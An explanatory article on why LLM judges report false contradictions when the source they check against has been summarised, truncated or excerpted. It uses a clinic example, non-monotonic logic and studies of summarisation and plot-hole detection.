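# False errors reported by LLM judges when the source text is shortened or incomplete

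## What an LLM judge compares, and how a shortened source misleads it

An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess a text, usually the output of another language model. A common task is checking the text against a source, such as a summary against the original article or a hospital letter against the patient's record. The judge reads both and reports the errors it finds. If it receives only part of the source, it can report a contradiction that the missing part would have resolved, and this false report looks just like a correct one.

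LLM judges took over work from people and simpler programs. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes both older methods. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, which works badly for open-ended writing. A language model can follow written instructions about what to look for, and it works faster than a person. Developers now use its verdicts to compare models, supply the reward signal in training and filter synthetic training data.

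You et al. write the basic arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where the judge J takes the text being assessed, x, and some supplied context, C, and returns a verdict ŷ. Apart from what the model learned in training, only x and C can affect the verdict. When the judge checks a text against a source, C contains the source, or as much of it as someone has supplied.

The *full source* is the complete text or record that the generated text should agree with. The *abridged source* is what the judge receives when someone has summarised, truncated or excerpted the full source, or when the record had gaps from the start. A *claim* is one checkable statement from the generated text.

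### Why the judge needs a source at all

Many errors cannot be detected from the text that contains them alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written answers in which human annotators have marked the mistakes. Someone had asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a home. The system found three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. A judge given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, the same judge flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

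Without the source, a judge can also flag correct sentences as errors. The share of correct claims that a judge reports as errors is its *false alarm rate*. On a set of news summaries called FRANK, Kumar and colleagues measured a rate of 80% when the judge had only the summary and 31% when it also had the article. When they replaced the article with a second summary, written by a person, the rate was 85%. They attribute this to omissions in the second summary, which can leave a faithful sentence without visible support. The second summary served as a shortened source, so this is a small example of the problem, though it comes from one set of articles and one judge.

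Using a more expensive judge did not make up for the missing text. The three judges in the study differed in price by a factor of 10 to 17, but on a separate set of 1,100 claims, all three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, where 0.5 is chance. With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

Having the source does not make the comparison easy. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a test with 2,000 pairs of answers and a supplied context for each pair. The judge has to pick the better answer. In one pair, about the American basketball draft, the better answer keeps to the context, while the worse one adds a claim about the Los Angeles Lakers that cannot be verified from the context. The judge evaluates each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and succeeds only if it is right both times, so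 guessing would score 25%.

The best model tested, OpenAI's o1, reached 55.3% overall. On the pairs that tested agreement with the context, it scored 84.4% for question answering and 59.2% for summaries, where the contexts were about four times as long on average. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current judges. The test treats the context as the gold standard and counts an addition that the context cannot verify against an answer. This rule is still in general use, and it is sensible if the context is complete.

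### Why the source arrives incomplete

Teams often shorten the source to save money. Model providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give for their judges range from $0.30 to $5.00 per million input tokens. If a team checks 50 claims one at a time against a record of 100,000 tokens, the judge has to read 5 million tokens, which costs from $1.50 to $25 for a single document.

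Models can also take in only a limited amount of text. The specialised judges that Xu and colleagues tested had context limits ranging from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and most of the stronger judges became less accurate as the context grew, even when it fitted within the limit. *An Evidence-Grounded Research Assistant for Functional Genomics and Drug Target Assessment* describes a checker that splits its work over several calls when the context is too long to process in one.

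A more selective approach is to search the source and give the judge only the passages that seem relevant. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does this for clinical text. The system breaks a hospital summary into claims, searches the patient's electronic record for facts that bear on each claim, and passes up to 50 of them to the judge. Agreement with doctors' labels rose with the number of facts and had not levelled off at 50, the most the hardware allowed. A judge prompt in *LongRM* (2025) goes further by supplying "several key clues" from a long document and telling the judge to rely on nothing else.

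Shortening the source this way can work well when it keeps the right sentences. Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text. The judge still found 98% as many of the marked errors as it did with the whole source, and its false alarms rose only slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. False alarms nearly tripled when the researchers instead removed only those sentences, so losing the small, relevant part of the source did far more damage than losing the rest.

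Sometimes the missing information was never in the record. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) discusses amendment records, which list the laws or technical standards that later ones have replaced. These records are seldom complete, because consolidated versions lag behind new notices and software that extracts the links between documents misses some of them.

Medical records can also be incomplete. The data behind *VeriFact* include notes from intensive care but none from other hospital units or outpatient visits. The doctors who wrote the original hospital summaries had access to the missing notes and had also talked to the patients. So a summary can contain a true sentence that has no support in the records the judge searches.

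### Supported, contradicted, not addressed

A source *supports* a claim if it implies the claim, and *contradicts* it if it implies the claim's negation. If it does neither, the claim is *not addressed*. "Implies" covers paraphrase and ordinary inference as well as word-for-word repetition. If the source is consistent with itself, every claim falls into exactly one of these three categories.

Some judges choose between two labels instead of three. With the prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a sentence gets the label "not faithful" whether it adds something new to the source or conflicts with it. The prompt also tells the judge to choose "not faithful" when in doubt. A reader who sees that label cannot tell which of the two problems the judge flagged.

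A third label is one remedy, though a judge can still misapply it. Chung and colleagues' system labels each claim Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, where Not Supported covers both contradiction and partial support. The judge chose Not Supported more often than the doctors did, and Not Addressed less often. In one printed report, the retrieved facts mentioned neither vomiting nor cardiomyopathy, yet the judge labelled the vomiting claim Not Addressed and the cardiomyopathy claim Not Supported. The judge may have counted the patient's extensive heart trouble as partial support, but the reason it gave was that the condition did not appear.

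Summarisation research has older terms for this distinction. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) uses "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the document does not support. A hallucination is *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material from the document and *extrinsic* if it adds material that a reader could not infer from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) ties the terms more closely to the three relations by defining intrinsic hallucinations as those that contradict the source and extrinsic ones as those that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

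These definitions do not quite match. One summary in the 2020 paper calls the politician Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". Maynez and colleagues class this as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it, but an unconfirmed statement would be extrinsic under the later wording. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning again, defining "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. The three relations are safer to use because they involve only a claim and a text.

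### Agreement with the source and truth in the world

A statement is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it is true in the world, and it can be one without the other. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but contradicts the document.

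Additions to a source can also be true. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, inserted the words "a city of the United Kingdom" into a news summary that mentioned Belfast. The phrase was not in the article, but it is true. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, use human labels that separate such "benign" additions from "unwanted" ones. Researchers still had some reason to suspect additions. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their 2020 sample were false, although the systems that produced them were far weaker than current models.

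A judge can mix up the two standards because it also uses its own knowledge. Qi and colleagues found that this knowledge biases verdicts. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges of question answering often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. An invented example avoids this problem, since a judge's only information about an invented clinic is the text it is given.

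The full source can also be wrong. Chung and colleagues note that patient records contain misdiagnoses and outdated text that staff have copied forward. Whether a judge has compared two texts correctly does not depend on whether either text is true. A *false error attribution* is therefore a judge's report of an error in a claim that the full source does not contradict, whether or not the claim is true.

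### The clinic example

Suppose the full source has three sentences: "The clinic closed on 3 March for repairs. It reopened on 10 March. Dr Osei saw 40 patients there on 12 March." The shortened source keeps only the first. A generated text makes four claims.

| Claim | Against the full source | Against the abridged source |
|---|---|---|
| A. The clinic closed on 5 March. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
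| B. Dr Osei saw 40 patients there on 12 March. | Supported | Not addressed |
| C. Dr Osei saw 60 patients there on 12 March. | Contradicted | Not addressed |
| D. The clinic has a garden. | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Claim A is a real error, and either version of the source is enough to show it. The claim concerns the day on which the clinic shut. (In the other sense of the word, a clinic that shut on the 3rd and reopened on the 10th was of course closed on the 5th.)

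Claim B is correct, and the full source contains it word for word. The abridged source doesn't mention Dr Osei or 12 March, so the accurate verdict on that version is "not addressed". But the omission can look like a contradiction, and a judge may make a false error attribution by reporting B as an error on the ground that the clinic had closed.

Claim D is different because neither version mentions a garden, so the cut does not affect how the claim should be judged. A judge whose task is to find contradictions should let it pass, and a judge with the two-way prompt from *Averaging Bias* should mark it "not faithful".

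If both numbers are totals for the day, claim C is a real error, but only the full source shows this. A judge with the abridged source might still correctly flag C but give the closure as its reason. That reason would be wrong, because the clinic was open on 12 March and the actual mistake is the number of patients.

Some researchers score judges in a way that catches this. Shah and colleagues test whether judges notice when an answer cites a document that a later one has replaced. They credit a judge only if it gives replacement as its reason, not if it complains vaguely about content. Xu and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, read judges' explanations for their correct verdicts. When they counted only the verdicts that rested on the right criterion, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average, though it fell less for verdicts on faithfulness than for most others.

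The judge's reason matters in the clinic example because a judge that rejects every claim about what Dr Osei did after 3 March will flag both B and C for the same mistaken reason. If a test contained only claims like C and ignored the reasons, that judge would get full marks.

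## Whether leaving text out can create a contradiction

In the clinic example, the judge reads only the true sentence that the clinic closed on 3 March, and may report that claim B is false. But the full source also contains that sentence, and it supports B. This is puzzling because a short argument seems to show that deleting sentences can hide a contradiction but cannot create one.

### The subset argument

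Call the full source D and the abridged source S, and treat each as a set of statements. A *situation* is one complete way things could have been. In the strict sense, a source supports a claim if the claim is true in every situation that makes the whole source true, and contradicts it if the claim is false in every such situation. Suppose that every statement in S is also in D, and that D is consistent, so at least one situation makes all of D true. The proof takes two lines:

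1. Every situation that makes D true also makes S true, so a claim that is false wherever S is true is false wherever D is true.
2. If D supports a claim, the claim is true in at least one situation that makes D true, so by line 1 S cannot contradict it.

Line 1 relies on a property logicians call Monotony, which means that whatever follows from a set of statements also follows from any larger set containing them (*Non-monotonic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001).

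The abridged source doesn't contradict claim B, because both are true in the situation that the full source describes.

Line 1 also covers claims that the full document D does not address, such as the one about the garden. If the shortened text S really contradicts a claim, then D contradicts it too, and the judge has found a real error. Deleting sentences can turn "supported" or "contradicted" into "not addressed", as it does for claims B and C, but it can't turn "not addressed" into either of the others.

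The argument holds only if D is consistent. Suppose a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy on one page and rules it out on a later one. An extract with only the earlier page contradicts the claim that the patient has no allergy, even though the later page supports that claim. Real records contain outdated text like this.

When D is consistent, a false contradiction has to come from the failure of one of three premises:

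- **No new statements.** S contains only statements that D makes.
- **Stable meaning.** Each sentence means the same in S as it did in D.
- **Nothing added.** The judge reasons only from what is in S.

### Summaries that go further than the source

The "no new statements" premise is slightly stricter than necessary. If D contains "most patients recovered" and the summary has "some patients recovered", the proof still works, because D implies the weaker statement. The proof can fail when rewriting makes a statement stronger. If "most patients recovered" becomes "patients recovered", a judge may read this as "all patients recovered" and reject a true claim that two patients did not recover.

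Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a summary as broader than its source if it dropped a quantity such as "75%", moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Dropping the quantity was the most common change. Three of the models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the prompt, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original texts. Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

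One of their examples shows how a summary that is broader than its source could mislead a judge. The original abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at one of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. Suppose a generated text correctly states that some patients did not respond, a detail found elsewhere in the full article. This is consistent with the abstract, but a judge that reads the summary literally may treat it as a contradiction.

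Summaries can also lose expressions of doubt. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked three models to summarise clinical documents for the next clinician on duty. The summaries kept only 50–55% of the findings that the researchers had marked. By the subset argument, those omissions can't create a contradiction. But of the findings they kept, the models rewrote 38–42% as definite, so that "possible pneumonia" could become "pneumonia". An instruction to preserve hedges reduced this to 24–29%. More than a third of the marked findings were denials such as "no pneumonia", so the percentages don't measure lost hedges alone.

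Only changes that make a statement stronger break the premise. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In the medical sentences, the effect also grew with repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which is worrying for anyone who condenses a record in stages. These rates are approximate because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, but the study's automatic rater matched average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

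The same loss can occur when the shortened text is the one being checked. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges.

### Copied sentences that change their meaning

A team could copy sentences from the source word for word instead of rewriting them, but a sentence's meaning can still depend on the sentences around it.

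*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) gives an example from a news story about Mount Everest. The story begins by saying that most climbers fail to reach the top but do leave their rubbish behind, and continues with "That's why" an Indian army team plans to collect it. One summarization program dropped the sentences about rubbish, so the climbers' failure seemed to be the reason for the expedition. Another, which extracted parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash". A judge relying on that summary could reject the correct claim that the climbers died trying to reach the peak.

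Zhang and colleagues had people check 1,600 summaries that 16 such programs had made from 100 articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. A word such as "he" or "that" referred to the wrong thing in 3.9% of summaries, and 1.1% made a false connection between statements. More often, a word had no clear referent (15.4%) or a connecting word such as "but" had lost the text it depended on (10.7%).

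In these more common cases, a false contradiction also requires the reader to guess wrong. Zhang and colleagues imagine a source that reads "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple" and an extract that reads "He eats an apple". The extract is true if "he" is John. A judge that takes "he" to be Jack may reject the correct claim that John ate the apple.

Keeping the first three sentences of an article caused the fewest problems of any method in the study, presumably because sentences that stay together keep the text they refer back to. The programs all predate today's large language models, but a system that searches a patient's record and passes on separate passages removes context in much the same way.

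Leaving text out can also create a contradiction when the source never asserted the copied words, for example because they came from a dream, a quotation or a hypothesis. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) uses a sentence in which the Australian prime minister rejects a warning that the country faces more attacks unless it withdraws its troops from Iraq. Someone who copied only the words about withdrawal would be saying that Australia is leaving Iraq, which is the opposite of what the prime minister meant.

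### The assumption that things stay as they are

None of this explains the false report about claim B. The abridged source is a complete sentence, copied exactly, and its meaning has not changed. So the contradiction has to come from something the judge added. It may have assumed that the clinic, which closed on 3 March, was still closed on the 12th, and that doctors don't see patients in a closed clinic. Both are *default assumptions*, which a reader takes for granted unless told otherwise.

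Early AI researchers ran into the first of these when they tried to describe actions in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of an object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Anyone would expect it still to be blue, but in classical logic this doesn't follow without a rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. A world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such rules. People instead use a rule of thumb called the common sense law of inertia, assuming that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence that it didn't.

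No list of exceptions to this rule is complete. For example, someone might move the object into a pot of paint, which would change its color. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because adding a new statement never removes a conclusion that followed from the earlier ones.

Non-monotonic logics let a reasoner withdraw a conclusion after learning more. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, then drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. In Raymond Reiter's 1980 version, a default rule has the form (γ : θ) / τ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that one may infer τ if γ is known and there is no evidence that θ is false. In the clinic example, γ is "the clinic closed on 3 March", and θ and τ are both "the clinic was still closed on 12 March".

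The abridged source contains nothing against θ, so the judge may infer that the clinic was still closed. The full source rules out that inference with the sentence "It reopened on 10 March". The conclusion therefore follows from S but not from the larger set D, and line 1 of the proof fails for conclusions of this kind.

The missing sentence doesn't have to show that the clinic was open. Logicians distinguish a *rebuttal*, which shows that a conclusion is false, from an *undercut*, which only removes the reason for believing it. "Dr Osei saw 40 patients there on 12 March" rebuts the conclusion that the clinic was still closed that day. "The repairs were due to take two days" would undercut it, because it leaves little reason to think the clinic was still closed, even though it doesn't establish that the clinic had reopened.

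The judge's inference about the clinic was reasonable on the text it had. In a good argument of this sort, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* notes, the premises can be true and the conclusion false. The judge went wrong by reporting a reasonable guess as though the source had ruled the claim out. (Judges may also assume that a source lists everything relevant, which is a separate default.)

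### The assumption that two sentences describe the same event

Suppose one sentence reports that a boat sank in the Pacific, and another that a boat sank in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used this pair in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* to explain a difficulty in building SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or neutral, which correspond roughly to supported, contradicted and not addressed.

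Always assuming that two sentences describe the same event works poorly as a rule for labeling contradictions, and so does never assuming it. Annotators who never assume it will find contradictions only between universal statements. If they always assume it, they have to label "I had a sandwich for lunch today" as contradicting a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court, because no single event could be both.

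Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by basing each pair of sentences on one photograph. Workers saw a caption, but not the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. If the caption described a dog lying in the grass, they could safely assume that "the dog" in any other sentence was the same animal. A judge checking a clinic's records can't safely make that assumption, because the records may cover many closures, visits and doctors.

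Some years earlier, de Marneffe and colleagues had adopted a looser definition of contradiction that included pairs of sentences extremely unlikely to both be true, because this fits how people use the word. By their standard, "Sally sold a boat to John" contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. They also assumed that matching descriptions referred to the same thing unless there was clear evidence against it.

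Their own detection program still needed a safeguard against this assumption. One sentence gave the diameter of Pluto's moon as about 25 miles, and another gave Titan's as 5,100 km. The program had to recognise that these were different moons before comparing the numbers. Adding a step to remove pairs about different events raised the program's precision (the share of reported contradictions that were real) from 55.1% to 61.9%. The share of real contradictions that it found fell slightly, from 32.9% to 31.7%. The test set had only about 80 contradictions, so the gain amounts to a handful of cases, though it is in the expected direction.

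Whether two reports contradict each other also depends on how often that kind of event happens. De Marneffe and colleagues compare two reports of attacks on Iraqi soldiers, on different days and in different places, with two sentences that put President Kennedy's assassination in Texas and in Washington. Attacks in Iraq were common enough at the time that the reports could describe two separate ones. Kennedy could be assassinated only once, so the second pair is a contradiction.

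Even calling claim A an error, the one plain error in the clinic example, relies on this assumption when the judge has only the abridged source. "The clinic closed on 3 March" contradicts "The clinic closed on 5 March" only if both are about the same closure. The clinic could have reopened on the 4th and closed again the next day. The full source makes this much less likely because it gives the reopening date as 10 March.

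Assuming that there was only one event is riskier when someone has removed the sentence that shows there were two. Suppose the full source also contained "The clinic closed again on 20 March for a holiday". A judge that saw only the sentence about the earlier closure might think the correct claim "The clinic closed on 20 March" had the wrong date.

### Could a judge do without defaults?

A judge that used no defaults would never make these mistakes, but it would also miss many real errors. It could not even report claim A as an error from the abridged source. Suppose the clinic had never reopened, the full source ended with the closure, and a model had made up the 40 patients. A judge without defaults would not report that claim either.

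Researchers who start with a strict definition of contradiction tend to end up allowing default assumptions. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) report that summaries written by language models led to more reports of plot holes than the original stories did. They first define an error as a statement whose negation is implied by the rest of the story. They then widen the definition to include the reader's beliefs about how the world works, because readers need common sense to find many plot holes.

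News reports require the same kind of background knowledge. In one pair from de Marneffe and colleagues, the first text describes police defusing rockets at a plant where some 100 people were working, and the second reports that 100 people were injured. The researchers mark this as a contradiction because defused rockets can't go off, but a reader has to assume that nothing else hurt the workers. Of the 131 contradictions they collected from news, Wikipedia and other real texts, 13% depended mainly on knowledge of the world, though not all such knowledge is a default.

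So it seems a judge has to use defaults. It can limit the damage from a wrong default by stating the default along with the error. For example, it would report that B is false *if the clinic was still closed to patients on 12 March*, rather than just that B is false.

The conditional report holds up well against the subset argument. Let H be the added assumption. Together, S and H strictly contradict B, and by Monotony so do D and H. The conditional report therefore stays correct however much of the source someone restores, although the full source shows that H was false. The plain report that B is an error becomes wrong once the judge sees the missing sentences.

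However, almost every contradiction depends on some default assumption. The judge would have to add "if both sentences are about the same closure" to its report on claim A, and a thorough judge could also add "if this is the same clinic" and "if both dates are in the same year". People would soon stop reading the conditions. It makes more sense to state only the assumptions that an ordinary missing sentence could overturn. Clinics often reopen, so the assumption behind the report on B is worth stating, but the possibility of two clinics with the same name is not.

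The judge also has to identify the default assumption it is relying on, which is hard because such assumptions usually go unnoticed. But it only has to list its assumption that the clinic was still closed, not foresee every exception. A person with the full source can then check that assumption.

When a system needs a plain yes or no, someone has to decide whether a conditional error counts. The philosopher John Horty discusses a similar choice about conclusions that can be reached through conflicting arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it reasonable to accept them when the value of drawing conclusions is high relative to the harm of being wrong, but not when errors are serious. By the same reasoning, a developer filtering a large set of synthetic training texts might discard any text with a conditional error, since losing a few good texts does little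 harm, but a hospital should not delete a true sentence from a patient's letter just because a judge reported a conditional error in it.

### Five ways of shortening a source

The table lists common ways of shortening a source and the premise each one typically violates. The examples add a few details to the clinic's story.

| Way of shortening | Premise it breaks | Clinic example |
|---|---|---|
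| Dropped event | Nothing added | Without "It reopened on 10 March", the clinic seems to have been closed on the 12th, so claim B looks false. |
| Dropped qualifier | No new statements | "Most of the patients recovered" becomes "The patients recovered", so a true claim that one of them stayed ill looks false. |
| Lost referent | Stable meaning | In "Dr Osei was busy. Dr Lind was on leave. She saw nobody that day", a cut removes the middle sentence, and "she" now seems to be Dr Osei. |
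| Cut ending | Nothing added | The text stops at "By noon Dr Osei had seen 25 patients", and the judge takes 25 as the total for the day, so 40 looks wrong. |
| Isolated excerpt | Stable meaning | The excerpt keeps "The clinic will stay shut until May" but not the next sentence, which explains that this came from a hoax notice. |

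## What studies found when the source was shortened

In an experiment similar to the clinic example, Ahuja and colleagues had a language model look for plot holes in 200 fairy tales and in summaries of the same tales. The model reported more plot holes in the summaries. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the model could find plot holes in complete stories, which they tested first.

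### Plot holes in complete stories

The researchers created stories with known errors by altering existing ones. A language model divided each story into three acts and listed facts about the characters and setting from the first act. It then chose a fact that mattered moderately to the later plot, and another model rewrote the story as though that fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In one story, some girls give the narrator a meal and leave, and he never sees them again. In the altered version, the girls are still there when two men carry in a corpse.

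To remove failed attempts, a model checked five times whether each story's changed lines conflicted with the first act, and a story stayed in only if at least four checks found a conflict. At least three people then read each remaining story, and about 70% passed. The finished test has 207 altered and 207 unaltered stories, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 longer stories, averaging about 2,700 words.

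Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the short stories, correctly judging whether a story had a plot hole 76% of the time. Nine English undergraduates did equally well on a sample of 50 stories, and guessing would score 50%. On the longer stories, o1 did best at 61%, and many models did no better than chance. A stricter score also required the detector to point to the right sentences. On that score, o1 got 0.53 on the longer stories, while a program that always answered "no error" would have got 0.51.

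For the experiment with summaries, Ahuja and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to detect plot holes and a second copy of the model, the "verifier", to check each one reported. If the verifier rejected a report, the detector ran again, for up to five attempts in total. On the short stories, adding the verifier raised precision from 0.73 to 0.81 but lowered the share of plot holes found from 83% to 63%.

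These figures also imply that the detector flagged about 15% of the unaltered stories. It found 63% of the 207 plot holes, or about 130, and a precision of 0.81 means that about 31 other reports were false. The same calculation gives 31% for the longer stories.

A few of the errors reported in unaltered stories were real, because human authors make mistakes too. People checked 37 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error reports on these stories, and a majority agreed with eight of them. The researchers left those cases out of the final scores.

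The false reports often came from misreading a character's motives, losing track of time or of who was alive, or treating magic as a mistake. Others came from reading a rule too strictly. In one tale, a buzzard promises not to try on any suit of feathers more than once, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a contradiction when he tried on several different suits. The model was given the whole story, so missing text can't explain errors like this.

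Ahuja and colleagues tested a much simpler method that uses almost no context. They took a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences, which was 91% accurate on a standard test, and ran it on every pair of sentences in each story. It flagged all of the altered stories, but also more than 90% of the unaltered short ones. They explain that two sentences can seem to conflict in isolation even though the rest of the story reconciles them. The number of comparisons also matters, because a story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs and one false contradiction is enough to flag it.

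### Fairy tales cut to 1,000 words

The summary experiment used 200 tales from FairyTaleQA, which also supplied the longer stories. Several models summarised each tale in roughly 1,000 words. The detector reported a plot hole in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of GPT-4o's summaries, the lowest rate for any model's summaries.

In one tale, a dragon is in a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. The summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku kept the sleep and the chase but left out the waking. The detector reported that the dragon could not be asleep for a year and also pursue the prince. Like "It reopened on 10 March" in the clinic example, the missing event shows that an earlier state ended, and without it a reader assumes that the state continued.

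In another summary, by GPT-4o-mini, a merchant sells the same cat three times, for 100, 200 and 300 dollars. In the original, the cat returns to the ship after each sale. In a third summary, of Hans Christian Andersen's story about Karen and her red shoes, an old lady has Karen's first pair burned and later gives her "the very red shoes she had admired". The detector treated these as the burned pair. In the full story, Karen had admired a princess's shoes, so here the cut changed what the phrase referred to.

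The detector correctly flagged these summaries, which don't make sense as they stand. False errors arise only when someone applies its reports to the original tale or uses a summary as the source for checking another text. For example, if a generated text says that the dragon chased the prince, it agrees with the tale, but a judge that has only the sentence about the year-long sleep might well reject it. Ahuja and colleagues did not test summaries as sources. In the closest result, from Kumar and colleagues, a judge raised far more false alarms when a human-written summary replaced the news article.

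The rise from 31% to 45% also can't all be attributed to omissions. The 31% for the original tales matches the rate at which the detector flagged unaltered long stories in the benchmark, so many of those reports were probably false alarms. The detector is less reliable on long texts, and the summaries were shorter than most of the originals.

This difference in length may hide part of the effect. The same detector flagged only 14% of the short stories in their original form. If a 1,000-word summary is about as easy to check as a short story, 14% is a fairer baseline than 31%, which makes the increase much larger.

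However, language models can add plot holes to a text they write even when shortening isn't the aim. When Ahuja and colleagues had models retell the short stories in a modern setting, the rate rose from 14% to between 27% and 53%. Some of the new problems came from the change of setting, such as a horse that talks to its owner in a present-day suburb without surprising him. The summaries could also contain mistakes unrelated to missing text. Ahuja and colleagues found that the models often left out critical information, but they don't say what share of the reports these omissions caused.

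A cleaner experiment would delete sentences from human-written tales without rewriting anything, then have people check which of the newly reported errors the deleted sentences resolve. It would also need a newer detector than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, because current models would probably make fewer mistakes like the one about the buzzard. But even a perfect reader of the summary could not know that the dragon's brothers woke him.

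Summaries can also mislead by changing the statements they keep. Peters and Chin-Yee found a broad conclusion, by their criteria, in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. In summaries made with a simple prompt, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

Brevity alone doesn't seem to be the cause. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries experts had written for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles. Lowering the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%. No judge used these summaries to check anything, so the study measures how often a source becomes distorted, but not how often the distortion leads a judge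 to report a false error.

### News articles without their opening sentence

Some researchers shortened sources without setting out to study the effect. Researchers working on automatic summarisation needed a large supply of articles with very short summaries. BBC news articles often begin with a sentence that sums up the story, typically written by the article's author. In *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) removed that sentence from each article and used it as the summary, with the rest of the article as the source. Their dataset, XSum, contains 226,711 of these pairs, taken from articles published from 2010 to 2017.

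Using each article's opening sentence as its summary was a convenient way to obtain human-written summaries, but it left every source without that sentence. News reports often give a full name or a location once and then refer back to it. One XSum source begins with "the incident" taking place on a beach south-west of Lisbon. The removed sentence reported that a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal and killed a man and a child.

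About 36% of the words in XSum summaries do not appear in the source, compared with 17% in two other news collections. Many of these words are ordinary paraphrase, so the figure doesn't measure how many facts are missing from the source.

Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators read each of 500 XSum sources and mark anything in its summary that the source did not support. In 76.9% of the journalist-written summaries, all three marked at least one word in common as a hallucination. They agreed on added information in 73.1% of these summaries and on misrepresented information in 7.4%, with some summaries in both groups.

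The annotators' task was to mark unsupported text, and the sources they saw often lacked the support. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' sentences were factual and left them out of the fact-checking stage. The marks on three quarters of BBC opening sentences therefore don't show that those sentences were false or that the annotators were wrong.

The figure shows how much can depend on a single sentence. The full article supports its opening sentence word for word because it contains that sentence. When the sentence is removed, the remaining text fails to support some part of it about three times in four. Opening sentences carry more information than most, so removing a sentence from the middle would usually have a smaller effect.

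The annotators' labels also did not distinguish true additions from false ones. The summarisation programs' additions were mostly false and the journalists' were presumably true, but the annotators gave both the same label because the text supported neither.

The 7.4% is harder to interpret. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, so "President Obama" in the summary counts as misrepresenting the source. If the original article was consistent and its other sentences kept their meaning, then by the subset argument, removing the opening could not create a real contradiction.

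Maynez and colleagues ran an automatic checker that classified each summary as entailment, neutral or contradiction. It labelled 20.0% of the journalists' sentences as contradictions, and 20.4% of the summaries from the best summarisation program, even though most of that program's additions were false. The checker had learned from pairs of single sentences, which prepared it poorly for whole articles, so some of the reported contradictions were probably misreadings. Running the checker again with the articles' opening sentences restored would show how many were due to the cut.

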